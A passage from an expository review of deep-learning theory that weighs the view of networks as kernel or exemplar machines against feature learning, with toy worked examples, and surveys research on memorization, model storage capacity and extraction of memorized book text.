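The formula is only the chain rule integrated over training. In his slides, Domingos presents its generality as a strength, but it also means the formula cannot explain why some networks generalize and others do not.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) starts from a well-known puzzle. A network with more weights than training examples can fit even random labels, yet the same training procedure usually generalizes when the labels are real. The formula holds in both cases. With random labels, the network's answer to a new input is still a sum of comparisons with training examples, but the answer is useless. The formula also holds for a straight line fitted by gradient descent, so it cannot explain what deep networks do better than straight lines.

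One reply is that the identity at least narrows the search for an explanation of generalization to the kernel. Machine Learning Times' *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* points out that the sum over examples is linear, so all of a network's nonlinearity is in the kernel.

Morel (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, a talk on his work with Guo and He, presents a theorem that connects the kernel to mistakes on new inputs. It applies to networks trained with squared error at a very small learning rate. Under certain assumptions, the error that remains after training lies almost entirely in patterns that the final kernel maps to zero, which further training could not correct. But the final kernel is available only at the end of training, so the theorem describes the remaining errors and does not predict them from the data and the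 architecture.

### Weights that keep only totals

The formula for a trained network has a separate term for each example, but the weights contain only the sum. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0. One example raises the weight by 1, and a later example lowers it by 1. For the input 3, the formula has two terms, +3 and −3, while for an identical network that was never trained it has none. Both networks have a weight of 0, so they give the same answer to every input and respond in the same way to any further training. The separate terms describe the network's training history, which nobody can recover from the final weights.

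Domingos does not claim that individual examples could be recovered from the weights, because on his account the weights hold the examples in superposition. How much of each example survives depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the others. If the gradients are all perpendicular, one can recover each example's contribution by taking the dot product of the total with that example's gradient. But there cannot be more perpendicular directions than weights, and large language models train on more tokens than they have weights, so some overlap is unavoidable. The theorem does not determine how much information is lost.

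The same point applies to safety training. For example, a network might have two weights, both starting at 0, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive output stands for unwanted behavior. Training on the input (1, 1) until the output is 2 brings both weights to 1. The table shows the result if safety training then reduces the output to 0 on a single input.

| Input used in safety training | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
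|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Safety training on (1, 1) removes the behavior completely, because the weights return to their starting values. Training on (1, 0) instead masks it, because the output becomes zero on that input but is still positive on the other two. The formula keeps a term for the original unwanted example in both cases, so the term's presence is no reason to think the behavior is still in the network.

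### Predictions from a kernel measured in advance

The best way to answer this objection is to use the kernel theorem to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. This requires knowing the kernel before the outcome.

AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes a theory that uses a kernel fixed before training. The theory treats a real network as infinitely wide, which makes training equivalent to regression with a known kernel, and then estimates how well that regression will generalize on a given function. Its predictions were accurate for finite-width networks too, at least in certain settings. This is a substantive result about similarity, but it does not rely on Domingos's theorem, and the infinitely wide networks it assumes do not learn features.

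A kernel measured after training can also be used to predict test results that are still unknown. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) bases its theory of generalization on the kernel at the trained weights. The theory can therefore explain why the number of directions that effectively matter can fall during training, which fixed-kernel theories are not designed to do.

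The experiment with printed digits by Guo and colleagues is a simple case of this kind. Accuracy tended to follow similarity under the kernel, though it didn't have to, so the result is some evidence that the kernel is informative. However, the sample was small, since the results in Morel's talk cover only ten printed images per digit.

### A theory with a changing kernel

Litman and Guo set out to explain generalization in networks whose kernel changes substantially. They divide the possible patterns of error on the training set into a "signal channel", which training reduces, and a "reservoir", which training leaves alone because the examples' pushes on the weights cancel out. For example, if the same input appears twice, labeled 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, a network that outputs 0.5 has an error of +0.5 on one and −0.5 on the other. The pushes cancel, so this disagreement remains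 in the training error but cannot affect the prediction for any other input. Litman and Guo prove that the same is true of every pattern in the reservoir, and they argue that much of the noise in the labels ends up there.

They also prove that, with squared error, the changes in a network's outputs on test inputs are an exact linear function of the changes in its outputs on training inputs, however much the kernel changes. In their experiment, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size and settled at 2.4 times. When they applied the linear function to the observed changes on the training inputs, the result had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes on the test inputs and a relative error of 0.165.

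One could object that this result is circular. Calculating the linear function requires the network's gradients at the test inputs throughout training, and anyone with the weights and inputs needed to compute them could run the network and see its answers. The high correlation confirms that the calculation works, but the calculation doesn't predict the answers in advance. The reservoir result is less circular, because one can identify the reservoir from the training examples alone.

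Litman and Guo's theory does lead to a forecast, through a new training rule. At each step, the rule in effect leaves out each example in the batch in turn and checks whether the others would improve the network's answer to it. For a single weight, this means multiplying the slopes from every pair of different examples and moving the weight only if the average product is positive. Slopes of 2, 1 and 1 give products of 2, 2 and 1, so the weight moves, while slopes of 2, 1 and −1 give 2, −2 and −1, so it doesn't. The rule uses only information available during training, and it could easily have made the results worse.

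Litman and Guo compared it with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in three settings:

- A network learning to solve a differential equation from noisy starting data reached a set level of accuracy in 2.4 times fewer steps than with the best-tuned version of AdamW.
- A small transformer learning division modulo 97 from a quarter of the possible cases reached 95% accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450.
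- A language model with half a billion weights was fine-tuned on human preferences after the researchers had reversed 30% of them. Its accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose from 0.566 to 0.641, and it stayed about three times closer to the original model.

These successes suggest that agreement between examples is a good sign of what will generalize. They are less direct evidence for the rest of the theory, because someone with no interest in kernels might also propose ignoring changes on which the examples disagree.

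Litman and Guo use "vacuous" to describe the classical limits on a network's error, which are too loose to be informative for large networks. This is a different problem, because Domingos's theorem sets no limit on the error.

### What a version with content must fix in advance

Some equivalence results do limit what gradient descent can learn. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* proves that if gradient descent with small batches can train a model successfully whatever the distribution of the data, then a combination of random features can, with high probability, approximate what the model learns. It also gives an upper bound on the number of features needed. If no combination of that size can approximate a function, gradient descent cannot reliably learn the function under those conditions.

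To make a comparable claim, someone who holds the exemplar view has to specify the kernel, and the weights at which to measure it, before seeing the outcome. For fine-tuning, they could measure the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, between the fine-tuning examples and a set of new prompts, and then predict which answers will change and in which direction. If the kernel is likely to change much during training, they also need a rule for how it will change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) works toward such a rule. It links the error that remains after a network has fitted its training data with later changes in the kernel, which can help the network start generalizing long after it has memorized its examples.

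The same paper points out that this delay can also occur when the features stay fixed, so its timing alone does not show whether a network has learned features. A successful prediction favors the exemplar view only if the feature-learning view predicts a different result.

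## The case that networks learn features

Under some conditions, a network's kernel is fixed before training. A network trained this way is strictly a kernel machine, so it fits the exemplar view as well as any network could. The main argument for the feature-learning view is that such networks perform worse than ordinary ones, because their features cannot adapt to the data.

### Networks whose kernel never changes

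Close to its starting weights w₀, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀)

Here f₀ is the network before training and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient at the starting weights. Linearization means replacing the network with the right-hand side. The linearized network can still be a complicated function of the input, but its gradients and tangent kernel stay the same however far the weights move. With squared error, training it amounts to fitting an ordinary kernel machine to the difference between the desired outputs and the untrained network's outputs.

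A real network behaves like its linearization only if its gradients hardly change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this condition holds as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, if the weights start at random values and their contributions are suitably scaled. A finite network's tangent kernel at the start of training depends on the random weights, but in the infinite-width limit it depends only on the network's depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights. It then stays constant throughout training, so neither the training inputs nor their labels affect it.

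Width has this effect because the wider a layer is, the less each activation has to change to produce the same change in the output. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 units, and the output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by a weight of about 1/100 (one over the square root of the width). The output rises by about 1 if every activation shifts by 1/100 in the helpful direction, because 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1. With a million units, the weights are about 1/1,000, so a shift of 1/1,000 is enough.

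### Lazy and rich training

Extreme width is not the only route to a fixed kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent can be made lazy by a choice of scale. If the output starts at zero and the designers multiply it by a large number, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, and the gradients have no time to change. In many networks, larger starting weights have the same effect. For squared error, the following quantity measures the scale:

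κ = (distance from the starting outputs to the targets) × curvature ÷ slope²

The slope is the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and the curvature is how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move. If κ is far below 1, training is lazy.

A network with two inputs and four weights shows the difference:

f = (u₁v₁ − c)x₁ + (u₂v₂ − c)x₂

The constant c is the starting value of each product, so the output starts at zero. The training examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with the desired output 1. The answer therefore depends on x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. The tangent kernel of two inputs x and x′ is

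K(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′

During training, the two examples' effects on u₂ and v₂ cancel, so these weights do not change. The product u₁v₁ rises until the coefficient of x₁ is 1. The table compares small and large starting weights.

| | All weights start at 0.1 | All weights start at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| κ at the start | 50 | 0.005 |
| Final value of u₁ and v₁ | 1.005 | 10.05 |
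| x₁ part of the kernel | 0.02, rising to 2.02 | 200, rising to 202 |
| x₂ part of the kernel | 0.02 throughout | 200 throughout |
| Similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) after training (maximum 1) | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Both networks end up computing f = x₁ exactly, so they give the same answer to every input. But only the first network's kernel has changed to reflect that the output depends on x₁ alone. After training, the two examples are nearly identical under that kernel but still almost unrelated under the second network's.

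The two networks respond differently to further training. Suppose each trains on one new example, (1, 1) with the desired output 2. In the network that started with small weights, nearly all of the change goes into the coefficient of x₁, so the output for (1, −1) rises from 1 to 1.98. In the other network, the change is split almost equally between the coefficients of x₁ and x₂. These changes nearly cancel at (1, −1), so the output there rises only to 1.005.

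The scale of the starting weights also affects what a network learns from too little data. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of a similar toy model. With large starting weights, training favored solutions with a small sum of squared coefficients. With small ones, it favored a small sum of absolute values, which tends to concentrate the solution on few inputs. The two-input network behaves this way if its only training example is (2, 1) with the desired output 2. Starting from 10, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ end at about 0.80 and 0.40. Starting from 0.1, they end at about 0.96 and 0.09. The coefficients from the small start are nearly right if the correct function is x₁, but further off than those from the large start if it is 2x₂, which fits the example equally well. Rich training can therefore be an advantage when the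 answer depends on only a few inputs.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a network of 200 hidden units, trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

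### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Yang and Hu showed that whether a very wide network is lazy depends on how its weights scale with width, so the result of Jacot and colleagues doesn't imply that all very wide networks are lazy. In the example with 10,000 units, suppose the output weights are about 1/10,000 instead of 1/100. Each activation must then shift by about 1 to raise the output by 1. The required shift is the same at any width if the output weights are about 1 divided by the width.

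Yang and Hu proved a general version for a large family of scaling rules. They considered networks that train for a fixed number of steps and change without diverging. As the width grows, either the network's features change by an amount that does not vanish, or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. Exceptions exist outside the theorem's assumptions, such as a network without nonlinearities in which only the first layer trains.

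In the fixed-kernel limit, the features after pretraining are therefore essentially the random ones the network began with. If developers replace the output layer and train on a new task, a pretrained network does no better than an untrained one, even if they fine-tune all the weights. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. The lists for American cities and states were essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit, whereas cities separated from states in the rich limit. The rich limit also did better than networks of finite width, which approached its performance as they grew wider.

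Modern language models are built on pretraining, which clearly helps with later tasks, so they cannot be close to the fixed-kernel limit. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the feature-learning view. It rules out the simplest version of the exemplar view, in which the architecture and the random starting weights determine what counts as similar. It does not affect Domingos's theorem, which allows the kernel to change during training.

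### Learning from fewer examples

If learned features are useful, a network that learns them should need fewer examples than a fixed kernel. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proved this for a class of functions. The input is a list of d random numbers, and the desired output is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r weighted sums of them, where r is much smaller than d. For example, a doctor might record 100 measurements of each patient, but the outcome might depend on only two weighted sums of them.

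With the fixed kernel of a lazy network, or with random features, the number of examples needed grows as dᵖ. For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, it grows as d²r + drᵖ. If d is 100, r is 2 and p is 4, these expressions equal 100 million and 21,600. They leave out constant factors, so they describe how the requirements grow, not exact numbers of examples.

The proof uses a simplified training procedure:

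1. Subtract the best linear fit from the desired outputs, which leaves the part that a straight-line model cannot capture.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer. Each hidden unit has a list of weights w, which is a direction in the space of inputs. The step replaces w with approximately a multiple of Hw, where H is the table of the target function's average second derivatives. The target does not vary along irrelevant directions, so H turns every w into a combination of the r relevant ones.
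3. Freeze the first layer and train only the output layer, with a penalty on large weights.

The d² in the formula comes from the second step, because a network with too few examples cannot distinguish H from noise. In the third step, the hidden units respond only to the relevant directions, so the problem has r dimensions instead of d.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on a degree-4 polynomial target with d = 10 and one relevant direction. The quadratic and degree-4 parts each contributed half of the target's variation. The network learned both parts almost perfectly. The random features and the lazy network's kernel learned only the quadratic part at the sample sizes tested, as earlier theory had predicted.

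The learned features also helped with a new task. In another experiment, Damian and colleagues pretrained a network on a function of one direction, then retrained its output layer on a different polynomial of the same direction. After pretraining on at least d² examples, the network needed only a handful of examples of the new function to do better than chance. With much less pretraining, it needed about d³ examples of the new function. Yang and Hu showed that pretraining cannot provide this benefit in the fixed-kernel limit.

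The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that the layers train one after the other, and that H reveals all of the relevant directions. Damian and colleagues show that the last condition matters, because H contains no useful information for some polynomials of a single direction. Their analysis suggests that any network trained by ordinary gradient descent would need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn these polynomials.

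The last step in the proof, fitting an output layer to frozen features, is still a kernel method. The network does better because the first step uses the data to build a suitable kernel.

### How far image networks move from their starting kernel

Researchers measured the same effect in networks trained on real images, mostly between 2018 and 2022. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two standard networks on CIFAR-10, both in the usual way and with the output multiplied by ten million to make training lazy. The two networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% accuracy on test images with usual training, and 61.7% and 56.7% with lazy training.

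This comparison exaggerates the value of learned features. The lazy networks also did badly on their training images, with accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0%, because the linearized problem was numerically difficult to solve. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and a method using random features that reached 84.2%. Fixed features can therefore account for much of the accuracy achievable on this task.

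Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied when a useful kernel appears. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then linearized it and finished training with the kernel frozen. A kernel frozen after only three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than the kernel before training. A kernel frozen after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs performed about as well as the fully trained network.

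The kernel changed very quickly in the first few epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate. In those early epochs, ordinary training did better than linearized training even with a very low learning rate, so large steps do not explain the whole gap. The later part of training still gives the exemplar view some support, because once the early epochs have shaped the kernel, a strict kernel machine can do almost everything the network does.

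Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) argued in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that comparing accuracies on one dataset can be misleading, because the ranking may change with more data. They instead measured how quickly the error falls as the training set grows, using the task of telling dogs from horses in computer-generated pictures. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, n.

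| Method | Error falls in proportion to | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | n^(−0.307) | about 10 times as much |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | n^(−0.213) | about 26 times as much |
| Starting kernel of the actual network | n^(−0.185) | about 42 times as much |

Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, the width and other settings within practical ranges, and the network kept its advantage. They also took kernels from trained networks and found that the more data a network had trained on, the better its kernel was at fitting a separate set of 500 examples. But a kernel from a network trained on a fixed amount of data did not match the network's rate of improvement as the data grew. In their experiments the kernel kept improving at a constant rate through most of training, whereas earlier work, including that of Fort and colleagues, had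 suggested that most of the change comes early. Differences in the networks and training settings may explain part of the disagreement.

Vyas and colleagues also found that widening a network helped at first and then made it worse, until its error approached that of the infinitely wide kernel. Yang and Hu's networks kept improving with width. The results are compatible because Vyas and colleagues deliberately used the scaling that becomes lazy at infinite width, while Yang and Hu used one that stays rich.

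Later theory has largely followed this evidence. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues describe the fixed kernel as useful because it can be solved exactly, but unrealistic because it leaves out feature learning and so tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. They report that theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Theorists have solved particular simplified networks in the rich regime, but they still have no unified theory of it. Fixed kernels may still be relevant to fine-tuning language models, which some recent evidence suggests is close to lazy.

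### Kernel machines that learn features

The results so far compare networks with kernels that do not adapt to the data. But a kernel machine can also learn its kernel, and one way of doing so comes from a regularity in trained networks. Simon and colleagues describe it as the "neural feature ansatz", where an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

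On the left, W₁ is the table of weights in the first layer. On the right, ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not the weights, so the right-hand side shows which input directions most influence the output. According to the ansatz, the first layer amplifies exactly those directions. The rule is inexact and only partly understood, but it often predicts the first layer's most important directions very well, and similar rules hold in deeper layers.

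In the two-input network, the rule holds approximately when the weights start small and fails when they start large. The first layer multiplies x₁ by u₁ and x₂ by u₂. After training, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so the right-hand side has the entries 1 and 0. If the weights start small, u₁² and u₂² end at 1.01 and 0.01, close to those entries. If the weights start large, they end at 101 and 100.

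Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the regularity into a learning method, the recursive feature machine, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The method starts with an ordinary kernel based on the distance between inputs and fits a kernel machine to the training examples. It then calculates the right-hand side of the ansatz for the fitted function and uses the result to stretch the input space along the influential directions and shrink it along the others. It fits the machine again with the new distances and repeats the process several times.

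If the correct function is x₁, the first fit will usually depend more on x₁ than on x₂. The next kernel therefore gives more weight to differences in x₁, so the next fit depends on x₁ even more. Eventually the kernel treats (1, 1) and (1, −1) as almost the same input, as the rich network does. The finished machine learns features, but it is still an exemplar model by construction, because it stores its training examples and computes its output as a weighted sum of similarities to them.

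*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for a trained network's features in its tangent kernel. For N examples, the kernel gives an N-by-N table of similarities between them. An eigenvector of this table is a list of N numbers, one per example, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The eigenvectors with the largest scaling factors are the dominant patterns in the table. Lin hypothesizes that these patterns match the features the network has learned.

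In the two-input network with a small start, the table for the two training examples has the eigenvectors (1, 1), which are the values of x₁ on the two examples, and (1, −1), which are the values of x₂. Their scaling factors are 4.04 and 0.04, so the pattern for x₁ dominates. With a large start, the factors are 404 and 400, so neither pattern dominates.

Lin tested the idea on a small network that had learned addition modulo 29, a task whose solution researchers already understood. The network represents numbers as waves of different frequencies. The kernel's 56 leading patterns matched the waves that the first layer uses for the separate numbers. For one of the two numbers, the match scored 27.5 out of 28, compared with 1.8 for random patterns. The next 56 patterns matched waves that depend on the numbers' sum and difference, with a score of 26.5 for the sum. The patterns for the separate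 numbers were present before training because of the kernel's structure. The match with the sum developed during training and grew fastest around the time the network began to answer new questions correctly. Some of this network's features therefore came from its architecture, as Domingos would expect, and some came from learning.

Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model from Google, using passages from simple stories. The leading patterns matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. This is early evidence from a small model and a comparison with a simple baseline, and Lin presents the hypothesis as a conjecture.

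The method also gives a feature's value for a new input, as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the examples, with the entries of the eigenvector as weights. In the two-input network, adding the similarities to (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives exactly 4.04x₁, whatever the value of x₂. The same quantity can therefore be described either as a feature or as a comparison with stored examples.

### What is left to disagree about

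These results contradict only a version of the exemplar view in which the kernel is fixed before training, which is wrong about most networks that work well. Psychologists' exemplar models have long included something similar to a learned kernel. In Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, a person can attend more to some properties than to others, which stretches the psychological space in the same way that a recursive feature machine stretches its inputs.

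Whether gradient descent only selects features, as Domingos claims, then depends partly on what "selects" means. The word is a fair description of the two-input network, because x₁ and x₂ are there from the start and training only changes their relative weight. In the problem Damian and colleagues studied, the network has to find a few relevant directions among infinitely many possible ones. Most researchers would call that learning a feature, though it can also be called selection.

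A more substantial question is how much information about the individual examples survives in the weights, and showing that a network learns features does not answer it. Starting from 0.1, the two-input network ends with exactly the same weights whether it trains on the original pair of examples or on (3, 3) and (3, −3), both with the desired output 3, so we can't tell from the final weights which pair it trained on. But a network with billions of weights might keep far more information about its examples.

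It also matters how much the learned kernel still responds to details irrelevant to the task. If the kernel depended only on x₁, comparing new inputs with the examples would give the same answers as applying the rule "answer x₁", so no test of the answers could distinguish the two. If the kernel also responds to irrelevant details, such as the wording of a request, the network's answers should be less reliable for inputs that differ from its training examples in those details.

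## How much of the training data is kept in the weights

A network can store information about particular examples. The clearest evidence comes from training on random labels, which follow no pattern, so a network can only get them right by memorizing them.

### Networks can learn random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the CIFAR-10 photographs and replaced each label with a random choice from the ten classes. Standard image networks still reached 99% to 100% accuracy on the training images, but only about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, one of these networks got 86% of the test images right.

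On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels, although the researchers hadn't adjusted any settings for the task. Networks also learned labels for images made of random pixels, and began to fit these sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because random images are easier to tell apart than photographs of similar objects.

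Memorizing random labels takes little storage, because the network has to tell the images apart but doesn't have to store them. A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 therefore take up about 166,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of the 1.6 million weights in the network that scored 86%.

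The experiment also doesn't show whether networks memorize data that do have a pattern. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real and random data. They trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data and recorded how often each of 1,000 examples was classified correctly. With real data, the networks were consistently right or consistently wrong on many examples, which suggests that they had learned simple patterns that fit some examples better than others. With random inputs, how often the networks were right varied between examples only about as much as expected by chance.

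Enlarging the training set also slowed training much more when the data contained noise. A new photograph of a cat partly repeats what the network has learned from other cats, but the network has to learn each random example separately. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. Methods such as randomly switching off units during training could also make noise harder to memorize while preserving accuracy on real data.

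They took this as a sign that learning does not require memorization. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) disputes that conclusion, because even these restricted networks memorized a significant fraction of the random labels and fit the real training data almost perfectly.

### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorizing particular examples can be necessary for doing well on new ones. Image and text datasets usually have a "long tail", in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different settings. A learner may be unable to classify a rare kind until it has seen an example. If the training data contain only one example of that kind, nothing else in the data supports its label,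 so the learner has to memorize it.

Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 photographs. Common kinds make up 80% of all photographs, 100 rare species make up 10%, and 10,000 oddities, such as a bird behind frosted glass, make up the last 10%. Suppose also that the learner classifies a rare species or an oddity correctly only if it has memorized an example of that kind, and that one example is enough.

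| | Frequency of each kind | Kinds that appear exactly once in training | Gain in accuracy from memorizing one | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare species | 1 in 1,000 | about 37 | 0.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Oddities | 1 in 100,000 | about 99 | 0.001 points | 0.1 points |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the 37 rare species. But each of the 136 kinds appears only once in the training data, so the data don't show which ones are likely to come up again. To gain the 3.7 points, the learner also has to memorize 99 examples that are almost useless.

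Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the cost of not memorizing:

extra error ≥ τ × (number of once-only examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training data, about 0.028% in the example. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit those examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

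By the same reasoning, if an example appears only once and its label is probably right, the best policy is to memorize the label, even though this means memorizing a few wrong labels.

The long-tail argument assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare example's label from the rest of the data, which depends on the learner's features. Feldman notes that the kinds of example need not match human categories, because they depend on the learner's own representation. A network with a good feature for beaks might recognize a new species as a bird without memorizing anything. The argument is therefore compatible with the feature-learning view, but it implies that a network must also store whatever its features can't predict.

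### Measuring memorization by leaving an example out

Feldman defines how far a training procedure memorizes the label of an example as the difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it)

The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is the difference, 0.75. A typical photograph scores close to 0, because a network would classify it correctly even without training on it.

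Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, giving each network a random 70% of the data. For every example, they could compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This took far fewer training runs than removing one example at a time and retraining, which would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000.

About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. The high-scoring examples were unusual photographs, outliers or mislabeled images. Removing this 32% reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen examples reduced it by 2.6 points. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, where the handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples.

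Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training image clearly affected the network's answer on one test image. These pairs involved about 9% of the test images. Most of these test images depended on only one training image, and the two usually looked alike. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the linked test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the linked images.

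This is close to the exemplar view, since a single stored case determines the answer to a similar new one. Some of the pairs are artifacts of how the dataset was put together. The strongest links were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the links were weaker.

Another of their experiments shows where in the network this memorization happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that one on random subsets. Only 38 training examples then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned to represent unusual images similarly to other images of the same class, so the last layer had little left to memorize. A network's features can therefore contain information about particular examples.

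*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, after earlier work on images. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as support, but adds that it's unclear how far the theoretical arguments apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

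### How much a language model can hold

A correct output is not enough to show that a language model has memorized it. A model may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it has seen the number or because it can do the multiplication. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate these two cases by measuring memorization in bits.

Their measure relies on a model's ability to compress text that it predicts well. If the model gives a text probability p, the text compresses to about −log₂ p bits. The amount memorized is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. For example, if a sentence takes 40 bits with the reference model and 10 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it.

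Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorize by training models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence was 64 tokens long, with every token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

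The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. But capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights in both their experiment and the 2026 one. Both experiments measured how much the networks stored with the training procedure used, and a better procedure might store more.

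Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text. A model largely memorized any dataset small enough to fit within its capacity. As the dataset approached that capacity, predictions on new text got worse. Beyond that point, predictions improved quickly and the model memorized less of each passage. One explanation is that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns. When trained on the largest datasets, with duplicates removed, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so those successes came from generalization.

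Real training sets are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, which is 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for an article of 1,000 tokens. That estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but the size of the weights file sets a limit that doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The file is about 32 gigabytes, so even if every bit in it stored text, it would hold only 0.017 bits per token.

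The weights therefore can't contain most of the training text word for word, even in compressed form. If good compression reduced text to 3 bits per token (a rough assumption), 29 billion bits would hold about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the training data.

This rules out the most literal exemplar view, in which a model could look up any of its training examples, but not Domingos's version, in which the examples are blended together. Still, an average article can leave only a very faint trace in such a blend beyond what it shares with other texts. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues predict that for today's language models, a standard test based on the model's loss can't determine whether an average passage was in the training data.

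### Books that models can reproduce

Averages don't show that models memorize some texts much more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books was memorized by 14 models with public weights. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model, given the text before it, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. This is a demanding standard, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 85% would have only a 0.03% chance of getting all 50 right.

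Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the large collection that the books came from. Yet it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. It could be made to reproduce the whole *Harry Potter* book almost exactly.

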